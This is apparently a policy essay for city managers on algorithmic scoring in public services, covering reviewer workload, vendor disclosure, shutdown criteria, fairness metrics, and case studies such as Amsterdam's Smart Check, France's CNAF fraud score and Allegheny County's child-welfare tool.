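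The model gives managers a reason to be careful with monthly quotas. If unused overrides expire, staff may use them on minor cases at the end of the month, then run out during a bad week. Managers should also exempt corrections of factual errors from any quota, because adding a missing child to a family's record makes the ranking more accurate, while giving a scarce place to one family denies it to another. The model also assumes that caseworkers judge gains correctly, which many of the bail judges discussed earlier did not, so managers need to check how overrides turn out.

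### What a reviewer can check in two minutes

Reviewers' time is scarce too. Suppose a city's system flags 40,000 cases a year, and a full-time reviewer has 1,500 hours a year for casework.

| Time per case | Hours a year | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 8,000 | 5.3 |
| 2 minutes | 1,333 | 0.9 |

In two minutes, a reviewer can catch some clerical mistakes by checking that a name and date of birth match, or that a figure on the screen agrees with an open document. They can't read a long file, phone the claimant or wait for an employer to send payslips, so they will miss most errors that only outside information would reveal, such as Robodebt's.

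Review time per case can also determine whether the system saves any money. If a vendor promises its software will free up five posts, two-minute reviews reduce the saving to about four, and 12-minute reviews leave the city needing slightly more staff than before. A manager should ask how many minutes of review a savings estimate assumes, then time reviewers on real cases.

As a compromise, reviewers could spend two minutes on every case and another 20 minutes on one case in ten. That takes about 1.8 posts, but it works only if reviewers can tell in two minutes which cases need a closer look. To test this, the manager could have staff spend 200 hours reviewing 1,000 random flags, at 12 minutes each. If 10% of those flags were wrong, the error rate for all flags would probably be between 8% and 12%. The sample would measure how well the system works, but it wouldn't protect people whose cases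 weren't in it.

### Should a city have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green objects that oversight rules can make unsuitable systems seem legitimate, partly because people mostly can't provide the protection the rules promise (Green, 2021). Green explains that people are not very good at making statistical predictions, "so why would they be good at evaluating them?" (quoted in Hindi, 2025).

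Oversight rules can also shift blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the system's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to deploy such a system. By the same reasoning, a manager who allows staff two minutes per case is responsible for errors that take longer than that to find.

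Green proposes that agencies justify a tool in two stages before adopting it. First, the agency publishes a report showing that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports any planned human oversight. The proposal would rule out some uses however accurate the tool was, and would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or entirely to people. Second, the public and its representatives review the report, and the agency can't use the tool without their approval. For cities, Green suggests a council vote, modelled on Cambridge, Massachusetts.

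A city could evaluate its planned oversight with the test suggested earlier for choosing overseers, giving reviewers cases that include known errors and the same time limit they would have at work.

One reply to critics of government algorithms is that the alternative is often flawed human judgement. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* that human decision-making in government is arguably more complex than digital algorithms and more open to abuse. The Colorado child protection trial supports the practical side of this argument, since children seem to have fared worse when social workers couldn't see the risk score. A long approval process that delayed the score would probably have harmed some children.

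Green answers that rejecting an algorithm doesn't commit a city to the status quo, because it can make other reforms. That is right, but those reforms also need to work and be affordable. The fairest test is to compare the tool and its reviewers with both current practice and the best realistic reform. The city should demand stronger evidence where errors are serious and hard to reverse, partly because one faulty rule can affect every case at once, whereas a careless official affects only their own cases. For example, a system that can stop someone's benefits needs much more proof than a voluntary permit check.

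### Getting evidence from vendors

A city often can't get this evidence from the company selling the system. San José had this problem when it asked vendors about privacy and data use. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to work on it together. Their GovAI Coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members. Carnegie Endowment (2024) singles out two of the coalition's templates as critical to reforming how governments buy AI: standard contract clauses and the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 questions for vendors.

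*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets. Vendors usually explained what their product was for, but 21 gave no performance results and 22 disclosed little or nothing about training data. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", a figure that means little unless readers know what the test contained. Answers are voluntary and often public, so vendors have reason to treat them as advertising.

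Even a vague answer from a vendor can lead to useful questions. For example, one vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through mandatory human review. A manager could ask who reviews the outputs, how much time they have and how many biased outputs they have caught.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that some contracts last a decade or more, so before signing, a city manager should ask for terms that let the city test the system on its own cases, obtain records of the system's outputs and suspend it without a penalty.

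### From adoption to shutdown

The manager first has to decide whether to use a system at all, by comparing it with current practice and with simpler changes, such as clearer forms. Seattle found that its permit requirements were sometimes too ambiguous to automate, and clarifying them would help applicants even without AI. The manager should also be prepared to reject a system after a trial, as Amsterdam did with a welfare-fraud model.

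Next, the city manager decides what the system is for. A permit tool might check whether documents are missing but not whether a building is safe, and a chatbot might give office opening hours but not legal advice. Any wider use should require a new decision based on results so far. New York extended its chatbot to more topics a year after learning that the chatbot's answers could be wrong.

The manager must then name someone who can stop the system without waiting for a council meeting. This person shouldn't be the project's sponsor, who may be reluctant to admit failure. Frontline staff should be able to pause the system's effect on a single case. The city also needs enough trained people to do the work without the system, or it may have to keep using it.

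Finally, the manager has to decide before launch what would justify stopping the system. Some events should be enough on their own, such as unlawful advice or a wrongly suspended benefit. Error rates need more care because small samples vary by chance. Suppose the limit is 5% and staff check 100 random cases a month. A system with a true error rate of 4% would exceed the limit in about one month in five. After one bad month, staff should therefore check a larger sample and stop the system if that sample confirms the problem. Missing data should also be grounds for stopping, so that nobody can keep a system running by failing to measure it. Before restarting the system, the manager should have someone other than the vendor confirm that the fault is gone.

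## How does a public scoring system come to discriminate?

A scoring system can discriminate even without data on sex or origin. It learns from past checks, which may have been more frequent for some groups, and from records that often mix honest mistakes with fraud. Permitted variables can carry information about protected characteristics. Even a fairly accurate score tends to flag more innocent people in a group where overpayments are more common. Amsterdam tried hard to avoid these problems in its welfare model, Smart Check, but abandoned it after a pilot in 2023.

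### From past investigations to a ranked list

To build a fraud score, an agency starts with old cases. Each has facts about the household, such as income and number of addresses, and a recorded outcome. The model will predict this outcome, called the label. Software builds the model by finding the combinations of facts that went with the label in the past. The model then uses the same kinds of facts about a new claimant to calculate a score, and staff either investigate everyone above a threshold or start with the highest scores and work down.

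France's family benefits agency, CNAF, calculates more than 13 million such scores a month. The French MP Catherine Couturier describes an earlier version of the model in *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*. Each variable had a coefficient between −0.81 and 0.89. The model added these up and converted the total into a score between 0 and 1.

In a model of this kind, each coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio, the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the odds of an overpayment. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court brief that the digital-rights group and its allies filed against the agency in January 2026, lists odds ratios from the current model. For months without pre-filled income data, they include 2.7 for averaging more than €250 a month from an in-work benefit, 1.9 for total benefits above €1,400 a month, and 1.5 for having a child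 over 19. Together, these three characteristics multiply a household's odds by about 7.7, which would raise a score of 0.10 to about 0.46. None of them is evidence of wrongdoing. An income of twice the minimum wage halves the odds.

### Skewed past checks

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 claimants, and 5% of each group were overpaid. Last year the agency checked 1,000 people in A and 4,000 in B, perhaps because its investigators concentrated on certain neighbourhoods. It picked people at random within each group and found every overpayment among those it checked.

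| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an overpayment | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Overpayments found | 50 | 200 |
| Recorded rate if unchecked people count as clean | 0.5% | 2% |
| People checked without cause | 950 | 3,800 |
| Overpayments missed | 450 | 300 |

A model trained on all 20,000 records, with unchecked people counted as clean, will rate B as four times as risky as A. If the agency divides next year's 5,000 checks in proportion to recorded risk, 1,000 will again go to A and 4,000 to B. The checks will find 50 overpayments in A and 200 in B, as the model predicted. The agency could check four times as many honest people in B as in A for years without seeing any evidence that the model is wrong.

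A strict ranking would be even worse. If group membership were the model's only information, it would rank everyone in B above everyone in A. All 5,000 checks would be on people in B, and the new records would show no overpayments in A.

Training the model only on people whom the agency checked fixes this if the checks within each group were random. They were in this example, so the rates match: 50 out of 1,000 and 200 out of 4,000 are both 5%. But real investigators pick people who look suspicious to them. If they check people in A only on strong evidence but people in B on a hunch, a larger share of their checks in A will succeed, and the model will overrate the risk in A instead. It is therefore hard to tell from the records alone which group a model will treat unfairly.

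Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A model trained on these cases will overestimate how many ordinary applicants need investigating unless its developers correct for the difference.

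### Honest mistakes in the label

A "fraud score" often predicts much more than fraud. Amnesty International (2024) points out that the French model is designed to flag anyone who has received an overpayment, including people who misread a form. The agency does set a minimum of €600, according to the minutes of a meeting about the new model, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025).

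Suppose 1% of salaried claimants and 1% of shift workers commit fraud. Salaried claimants earn the same every month, so only another 4% make an honest mistake in reporting their income. Shift workers report a different figure each time, and another 14% make an honest mistake. If the label is "overpaid", it applies to 5% of salaried claimants and 15% of shift workers. The score will rate shift workers as three times as risky, although they are no more likely to commit fraud. An investigator who treats a high score as a sign of dishonesty will usually be wrong about both groups, but will wrongly suspect many more shift workers.

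French single parents may be in a similar position. According to the minutes, 31% of single-parent families have a prolonged overpayment, compared with 18% of all households that receive benefits. These figures don't show how many meant to mislead the agency. Someone at the meeting warned that publishing data on single parents' reporting errors could revive old suspicions that they hide paid work or falsely claim to live alone.

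Amsterdam's label had a different weakness. The city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation, so a caseworker's prejudice could be recorded in the training data as a fact about the applicant.

A label that includes honest mistakes can still be reasonable if the agency responds with help, but it becomes a problem when the agency treats everyone on the list as a suspect. Someone whose overpayment is found after two months owes less than someone whose overpayment is found after two years, and preventing debt was one of Amsterdam's stated aims. An agency can also prevent the mistakes. France has begun to pre-fill claimants' income data. In the part of the new model that covers pre-filled months, single-parent families make up 40% of the highest 5% of scores, compared with 43% in the part that covers earlier months.

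### Proxies

Leaving out sex and nationality doesn't remove that information if other variables correlate with them. A crude example is the fraud model that the consultancy Accenture built for Rotterdam, which used 315 variables. The city began using it in 2018 and has since dropped it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reports that the variables included language courses, neighbourhood, household composition and past partners. When journalists tested the model, a non-Dutch mother with money problems was among the highest-risk profiles, and her score was higher still if she was young and spoke little Dutch. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested the model for bias against vulnerable groups.

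Van Schie and colleagues argue that officials could have spotted the bias before launch by examining the variables and the history of Dutch welfare policy behind them. Officials could certainly have questioned the variable on language courses. But Amsterdam examined its variables and left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, and its first model was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Several harmless-looking facts can together reveal a good deal about a person's origin, so a city also has to compare the model's results across groups.

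Some proxies are hard to give up because they also affect what people are entitled to. CNAF's working group considered it unavoidable that the model reflects people's economic situation, since many benefits, including those with the most errors, depend on income. The model also raises the score of couples in which the claimant's partner has no job. The agency says it does this because information about these partners' work is often wrong or out of date.

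That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the variable is worth the harm it does. The agency could test this by running the model with and without the variable, for the same number of checks. If dropping it meant finding 10 fewer overpayments but spared 500 honest families an investigation, keeping the variable would be hard to defend.

### When overpayments are more common in one group

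Suppose now that the past checks were random and the label is accurate, but overpayments really are more common in one group than another. Four quantities describe how a system treats a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group with an overpayment.
- TPR, the true positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of people with an overpayment whom the system flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have an overpayment.
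- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without an overpayment whom the system flags.

In every group, they satisfy the identity

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

This follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, the system correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N* people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people without an overpayment gives the false positive rate.

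Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, the system finds 60% of overpayments (TPR = 0.6) and half of its flags are correct (PPV = 0.5).

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| People with an overpayment | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| People without an overpayment | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

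A flag is equally likely to be correct in groups C and D, and the system finds the same share of overpayments in both. Yet an honest person in D is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an honest person in C.

The agency could reduce D's false positive rate to 6.7% by flagging fewer people there, but if half of the flags were still right, it would find only 27% of D's overpayments. To keep finding 60%, it would need 69% of its flags in D to be right, which would take better information about the people there. Flags would then be more reliable in D than in C.

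When base rates differ between groups, a system that finds some overpayments but also flags some people without one cannot have the same positive predictive value (PPV), true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for every group. Flagging the same share of each group doesn't solve the problem. If TPR and FPR are also equal across groups, the system must flag people without an overpayment at the same rate as people with one, which makes it useless.

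The mathematics rules out complete equality, but a poor model can still become fairer on several measures at once, for example if its developers get better data about the group it serves worst. The mathematics therefore doesn't support the stronger claim by Lighthouse Reports that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another.

### Choosing a fairness criterion

Each criterion protects a different interest. If PPV is equal, investigators have no reason to take a flag more seriously for one group than another. Equal false positive rates give honest people the same risk of investigation in every group. Equal true positive rates make an overpayment equally likely to be caught in every group, and equal flagging rates spread investigations evenly across groups, regardless of who has been overpaid.

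Statisticians can work out the consequences of each choice, but they can't determine how many missed overpayments are acceptable in order to treat honest parents equally. That is a political decision because it distributes a burden among citizens, so elected representatives should make it. They should do so before they see the model's results, because an agency that chooses afterwards can pick whichever measure makes its model look fair.

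An agency could equalise false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for one nationality, but treating people differently because of their nationality may itself be unlawful.

### How far down the list to go

The choice of threshold can turn a moderate difference between groups into a large one, because a group that tends to score somewhat higher than others usually makes up a larger share of the very highest scores. In France, single-parent families account for 27% of prolonged and large overpayments. Under the model CNAF introduced in 2018, they accounted for 43% of the highest 5% of scores and 49% of the highest 1%.

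This matters because French staff see files in order of score and check nearly all of the top 1%. CNAF's minutes estimate how the families checked would change if staff went further down the list:

| | Top 1% checked | Top 5% checked |
|---|---|---|
| Households checked | 138,000 | 690,000 |
| Share that are single-parent families | About 50% | 40–43% |
| Single-parent families checked | About 69,000 | 276,000–297,000 |

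Checking more households would make the shares look fairer, but it would also subject at least four times as many single-parent families to a check. As with scarce housing places, an agency should report both relative and absolute numbers.

### Amsterdam's attempt to be fair

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over false fraud accusations against parents who claimed childcare benefits. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

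The model used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each variable contributed to a score. Applicants who scored above 0.56 were referred to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes.

Data protection bodies and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but a 15-member council of benefit recipients and their advocates criticized it and persuaded the city to remove age and some other variables. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

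The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This is close to equalising FPR but not the same, because FPR divides only by the people who needed no investigation. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
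|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the share of its flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

The published figures imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as investigation-worthy, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. According to the identity, that difference would produce nearly the whole gap in false positive rates even if PPV and TPR had been the same for both groups. But the figures can't show whether non-Dutch applicants had more problems in their applications or the people who judged them were stricter.

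In a first test, the city ran the model on about a year of past applications, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against people with a non-Western nationality, and it was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

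The city then corrected the model by reweighting the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating. If each non-Western applicant worth investigating counts as five-sixths of a case, and each of the other non-Western applicants counts as one and a quarter, the two groups have a total weight of 50 each. Swapping the weights gives the same totals for Western applicants. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to rely on variables that correlate with nationality.

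Reweighting removed most of the gap in false positives between Western and non-Western applicants. But the difference in how reliable flags were for Dutch and non-Dutch people grew substantially, and so did a bias against full-time parents, which the city had not looked for. The digital-rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who had advised the city informally, warned that the corrected model could still discriminate against a smaller group such as women with a migration background. A city can check for this, but as it combines more characteristics, the groups soon become too small to give reliable results.

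### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The training data contained a far higher share of problem cases than ordinary applications do, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low and produced too many flags. Lighthouse Reports suggests that raising the threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Reweighting balances the training data, but that balance may not hold for new applicants who differ from those in the data. The reweighting may also have been too strong.

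Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Even a model that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large in about one pilot in 13. The city could have extended the pilot to test this, but more applicants would have faced investigations.

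The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, although he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model didn't discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the council in November 2023 that he had stopped the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that he later told the council he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias".

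The system's entry in the city's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but gives no reason. When last updated in September 2025, the entry still stated that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and treated most groups more equally than existing practice. Both claims predate the pilot, which contradicted at least the claim about accuracy.

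Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it also meant going back to caseworkers who have their own biases. He is right that the city should hold its caseworkers to account as well as the model, and its promised report on staff bias has been postponed several times. But Smart Check also failed to meet the city's other standards. It led to more investigations without clearly finding problems more often, which gave the city little reason to replace its caseworkers, even if the system was no more biased than they were.

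The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. De Zwart suggests that a city could instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. Such a model could also miss some groups more than others, but a false positive would usually mean an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit.

### The French family benefits score

Amsterdam stopped after a pilot, while CNAF has used risk scores for well over a decade. In January 2026, the agency replaced its 2018 model with the 2025 model, whose code it published. The new model calculates separate scores for months with and without pre-filled income data, then combines them.

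CNAF's statistics department compared the highest 5% of scores with all households that receive benefits. According to the claimants' brief, the October 2025 study found the same groups over-represented under both models. They include:

- single-parent families, especially those headed by women
- households in which the claimant or their partner is unemployed, and those with an income no higher than the minimum wage
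- families that receive an allowance for a disabled child
- couples in which one or both partners are foreign, and households in which the claimant or their partner comes from outside the EU.

The legal challenge began in October 2024, when 15 organisations went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to a brief published by the social workers' association ANAS, they asked it to annul the agency's implicit refusal to withdraw the system. Ten more organisations, including trade unions and European rights groups, joined in January 2026 (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). France's rights ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, had also told the court that the algorithm discriminates.

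The claimants argue that the model discriminates directly whenever a legally protected characteristic raises someone's score. This argument is much broader in France than it would be in many countries, because French law prohibits discrimination based on economic vulnerability and family situation as well as sex and origin. The claimants also argue that the over-representation of protected groups is indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification.

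CNAF says it needs the disputed information to calculate benefits, and denies that its own study is reliable or significant evidence of discrimination. It accepts that the score "by construction" tends to select low-income households more than well-off ones. But it argues that selecting cases at random, or by the largest payments, would put different pressure on certain groups.

The agency's reply on direct discrimination seems weak. As the claimants point out, the agency may need to know how many children a family has in order to pay it the right amount, but that doesn't by itself justify investigating the family more often. The agency has a better case on single parents. Its working group concluded that the variable for a couple's employment did not discriminate directly against them, because 98% of single-parent families fall in the variable's neutral category.

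The dispute over indirect discrimination depends more on evidence. Single-parent families account for 49% of the top 1% of the 2018 scores but only 27% of the large, prolonged overpayments. This gap doesn't prove that the model exaggerates their risk, since even an accurate ranking can concentrate a higher-risk group at the top. A more direct test would compare single parents with other people who had similar scores. If checks found overpayments less often among the single parents, the model would be overestimating their risk.

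Even an accurate score must find enough additional overpayments to justify the burden on these groups. CNAF reports that it detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. But that total comes from 29.2 million checks of all kinds, and the score led to only about 160,000 checks in 2024, so the total is weak evidence of the score's contribution. The claimants maintain that the agency's own statistics show the score is less effective than other kinds of check. The working group recommended collecting data from real checks under the new model and repeating its analysis of single parents for nationality and disability.

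The claimants also rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. They argue, following the SCHUFA judgment, that calculating the score is itself the decision, since staff check nearly everyone in the top 1%. CNAF denies this and says staff don't have direct access to the scores. Its working group noted that 37% of files with scores of at least 0.9 went unchecked for a year, which suggests that a high score doesn't automatically lead to a check. But people near the top of the list could still be almost certain to face one.

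La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026. As of early December, no ruling appears to have been published. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which could decide whether its reasoning in SCHUFA also applies to public benefits.

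## Can an official's review stop a discriminatory score?

An official's review can reduce the discrimination a score causes but usually can't stop it. Officials who see only the people a score has flagged can't tell that the list is skewed, and clearing someone doesn't undo the investigation. The most encouraging evidence comes from a US county where staff decide on nearly every case, including those with low scores. Benefit-fraud systems rarely work that way, so agencies that use them need safeguards that act on the whole list.

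### What a perfect reviewer would miss

In the earlier example, an agency checks 10% of the claimants in group A and 40% of those in group B, although overpayments are equally common in both. Even if its officials judge every file correctly, honest people in B are four times as likely as those in A to be investigated, and people in B with an overpayment are four times as likely to have to repay it. The officials cannot detect this from the files they see, because in each group one file in 20 contains an overpayment. Each file may also contain a sensible reason for a check, such as a recent change of address. To notice the problem, an official would need to know how many people in A had also moved but were not flagged.

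If officials can drop a case before the investigation starts, they can spare some honest people in B. But they can't find the 90% of overpayments in A that the agency misses, because nobody sends them those files.

A review can also come too late to prevent harm. The EDPS gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. An officer who later releases an innocent person corrects the system's mistake, but only after the arrest. Likewise, a benefits officer who clears a family after a home visit and two months without payments has not prevented most of the harm.

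### Recruiters and lenders who knew the AI was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report results for 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half in human resources and half in banking. A shorter paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, explains how they built the AI.

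The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". To measure how well they worked, the researchers had them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure how reliably they repaid loans, the researchers gave them money that tripled in value and let them choose how much to return. They then trained two kinds of model to predict which applicants would do well:

- The generic models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
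- The fair models left out gender and nationality.

These models were fair only in a limited sense, since other variables can act as proxies for gender and nationality. The researchers had tried a standard toolkit for correcting bias, but couldn't get satisfactory results for both at the same time. Leaving both out reduced accuracy from about 91% to 85%.

Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told the generic-AI group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but that group followed its AI as often as the fair-AI group did.

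Neither group followed the AI closely. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the AI still changed the overall pattern of their choices. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

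Professionals who had said they preferred men, or their own compatriots, tended to choose them, and to the same degree whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their preferences. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that people were equally biased in every condition and the generic AI added its own bias.

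In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment described their role as representing their employer. They put its interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

None of the participants was acting as a public official. Officials have a legal duty to treat people equally and normally earn nothing extra from a claimant's behaviour, so they might resist a biased score more. But the professionals knew about the bias and could compare a man and a woman side by side, advantages that a benefits officer lacks. The effect sizes probably don't carry over to public offices, but the experiment is good reason to doubt that a final human decision will filter out bias by itself. The interviews are too few to show how common deference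 to employers is, though staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme behaved in much the same way.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Officials can also make a score more discriminatory by following it mainly when it fits a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. An official might accept a high fraud score for a migrant without question but look for an innocent explanation when a neighbour gets the same score.

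Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

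The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, and selective adherence did not appear. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The participants may also have guessed which answer was acceptable, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance. If the scandal is the explanation, selective adherence could return as memories fade.

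In another Dutch experiment that Gaudeul and colleagues cite, police officers trusted an AI's recommendations more when these confirmed their own judgement. Officers can do this without prejudice, since it is reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with other evidence. But an officer whose judgement is prejudiced will feel that the data support it when the AI's recommendation matches it.

The racial gap in detention widened after Kentucky judges began using a risk score for bail. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises two reasons that Albright found. Judges overrode recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more. The second pattern could widen the gap even if every judge treated Black and white defendants identically, so nobody could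 detect it by reviewing one judge's cases.

### Staff who corrected wrong scores

The main evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff who screen reports of child neglect there have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They decide whether to send an investigator, but they need a supervisor's approval to decide against it when the score is among the highest.

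A software fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study what staff did with wrong scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the displayed score was sometimes too low or too high. The researchers compared it with the score the model should have produced. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

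Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high, which are the more worrying error for people on a fraud list. They investigated 66% of reports when the tool displayed a score that required a supervisor's approval to drop the case, and still investigated 57% when it displayed such a score by mistake.

The study also looked at scores the model had miscalculated, which is a different problem from discrimination. Staff could still see the family's correct history in the county's records, which they had learned to read before the tool existed. A discriminatory model that works as designed produces no such mismatch between the score and the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired after the tool's launch would do as well. Because the study was retrospective, it can't show which of these working conditions made the difference.

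### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared racial disparities in staff decisions with those that would have occurred if the tool had decided alone. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The last row below uses their published counts to make the same comparison at a stricter cut-off.

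| Share of reported children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, only cases needing approval to drop | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main comparison is not quite fair to the tool, because investigating every child who scores at least 15 would cover 58% of children, more than staff investigated. But the tool's gap is still wider than the staff's at the stricter cut-off, which would select only 26% of children. So the choice of cut-off doesn't seem to explain the whole difference.

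The first two rows suggest that staff mostly prevented the tool from widening the gap, which was almost the same before the tool arrived. They did this partly by discounting some of the information behind the score. The research lab GroupLens (2022), in a post about the study, quotes one worker explaining that a prison sentence ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone predicted the outcomes it was built to predict 4.5 percentage points more accurately than staff using it, but in the new data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate.

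Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant to use the tool on its own. They compared decisions from before and after the tool's launch, using data from 2010 to 2020. Before the launch, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mainly among the high-risk reports that staff had to investigate by default. The gap in removals from home also narrowed by about 1.7 points.

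Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and their method assumes that the gap would have followed its earlier trend without it. They also studied a longer period than Stapleton and colleagues and counted reports instead of children, which may explain why they found a larger improvement. Both results could be right, because the tool's scores alone could be more discriminatory than staff decisions even if staff discriminate less with the tool than they did before. The Colorado child protection trial also suggests that staff discriminate less when they use a tool, although it included few Black children.

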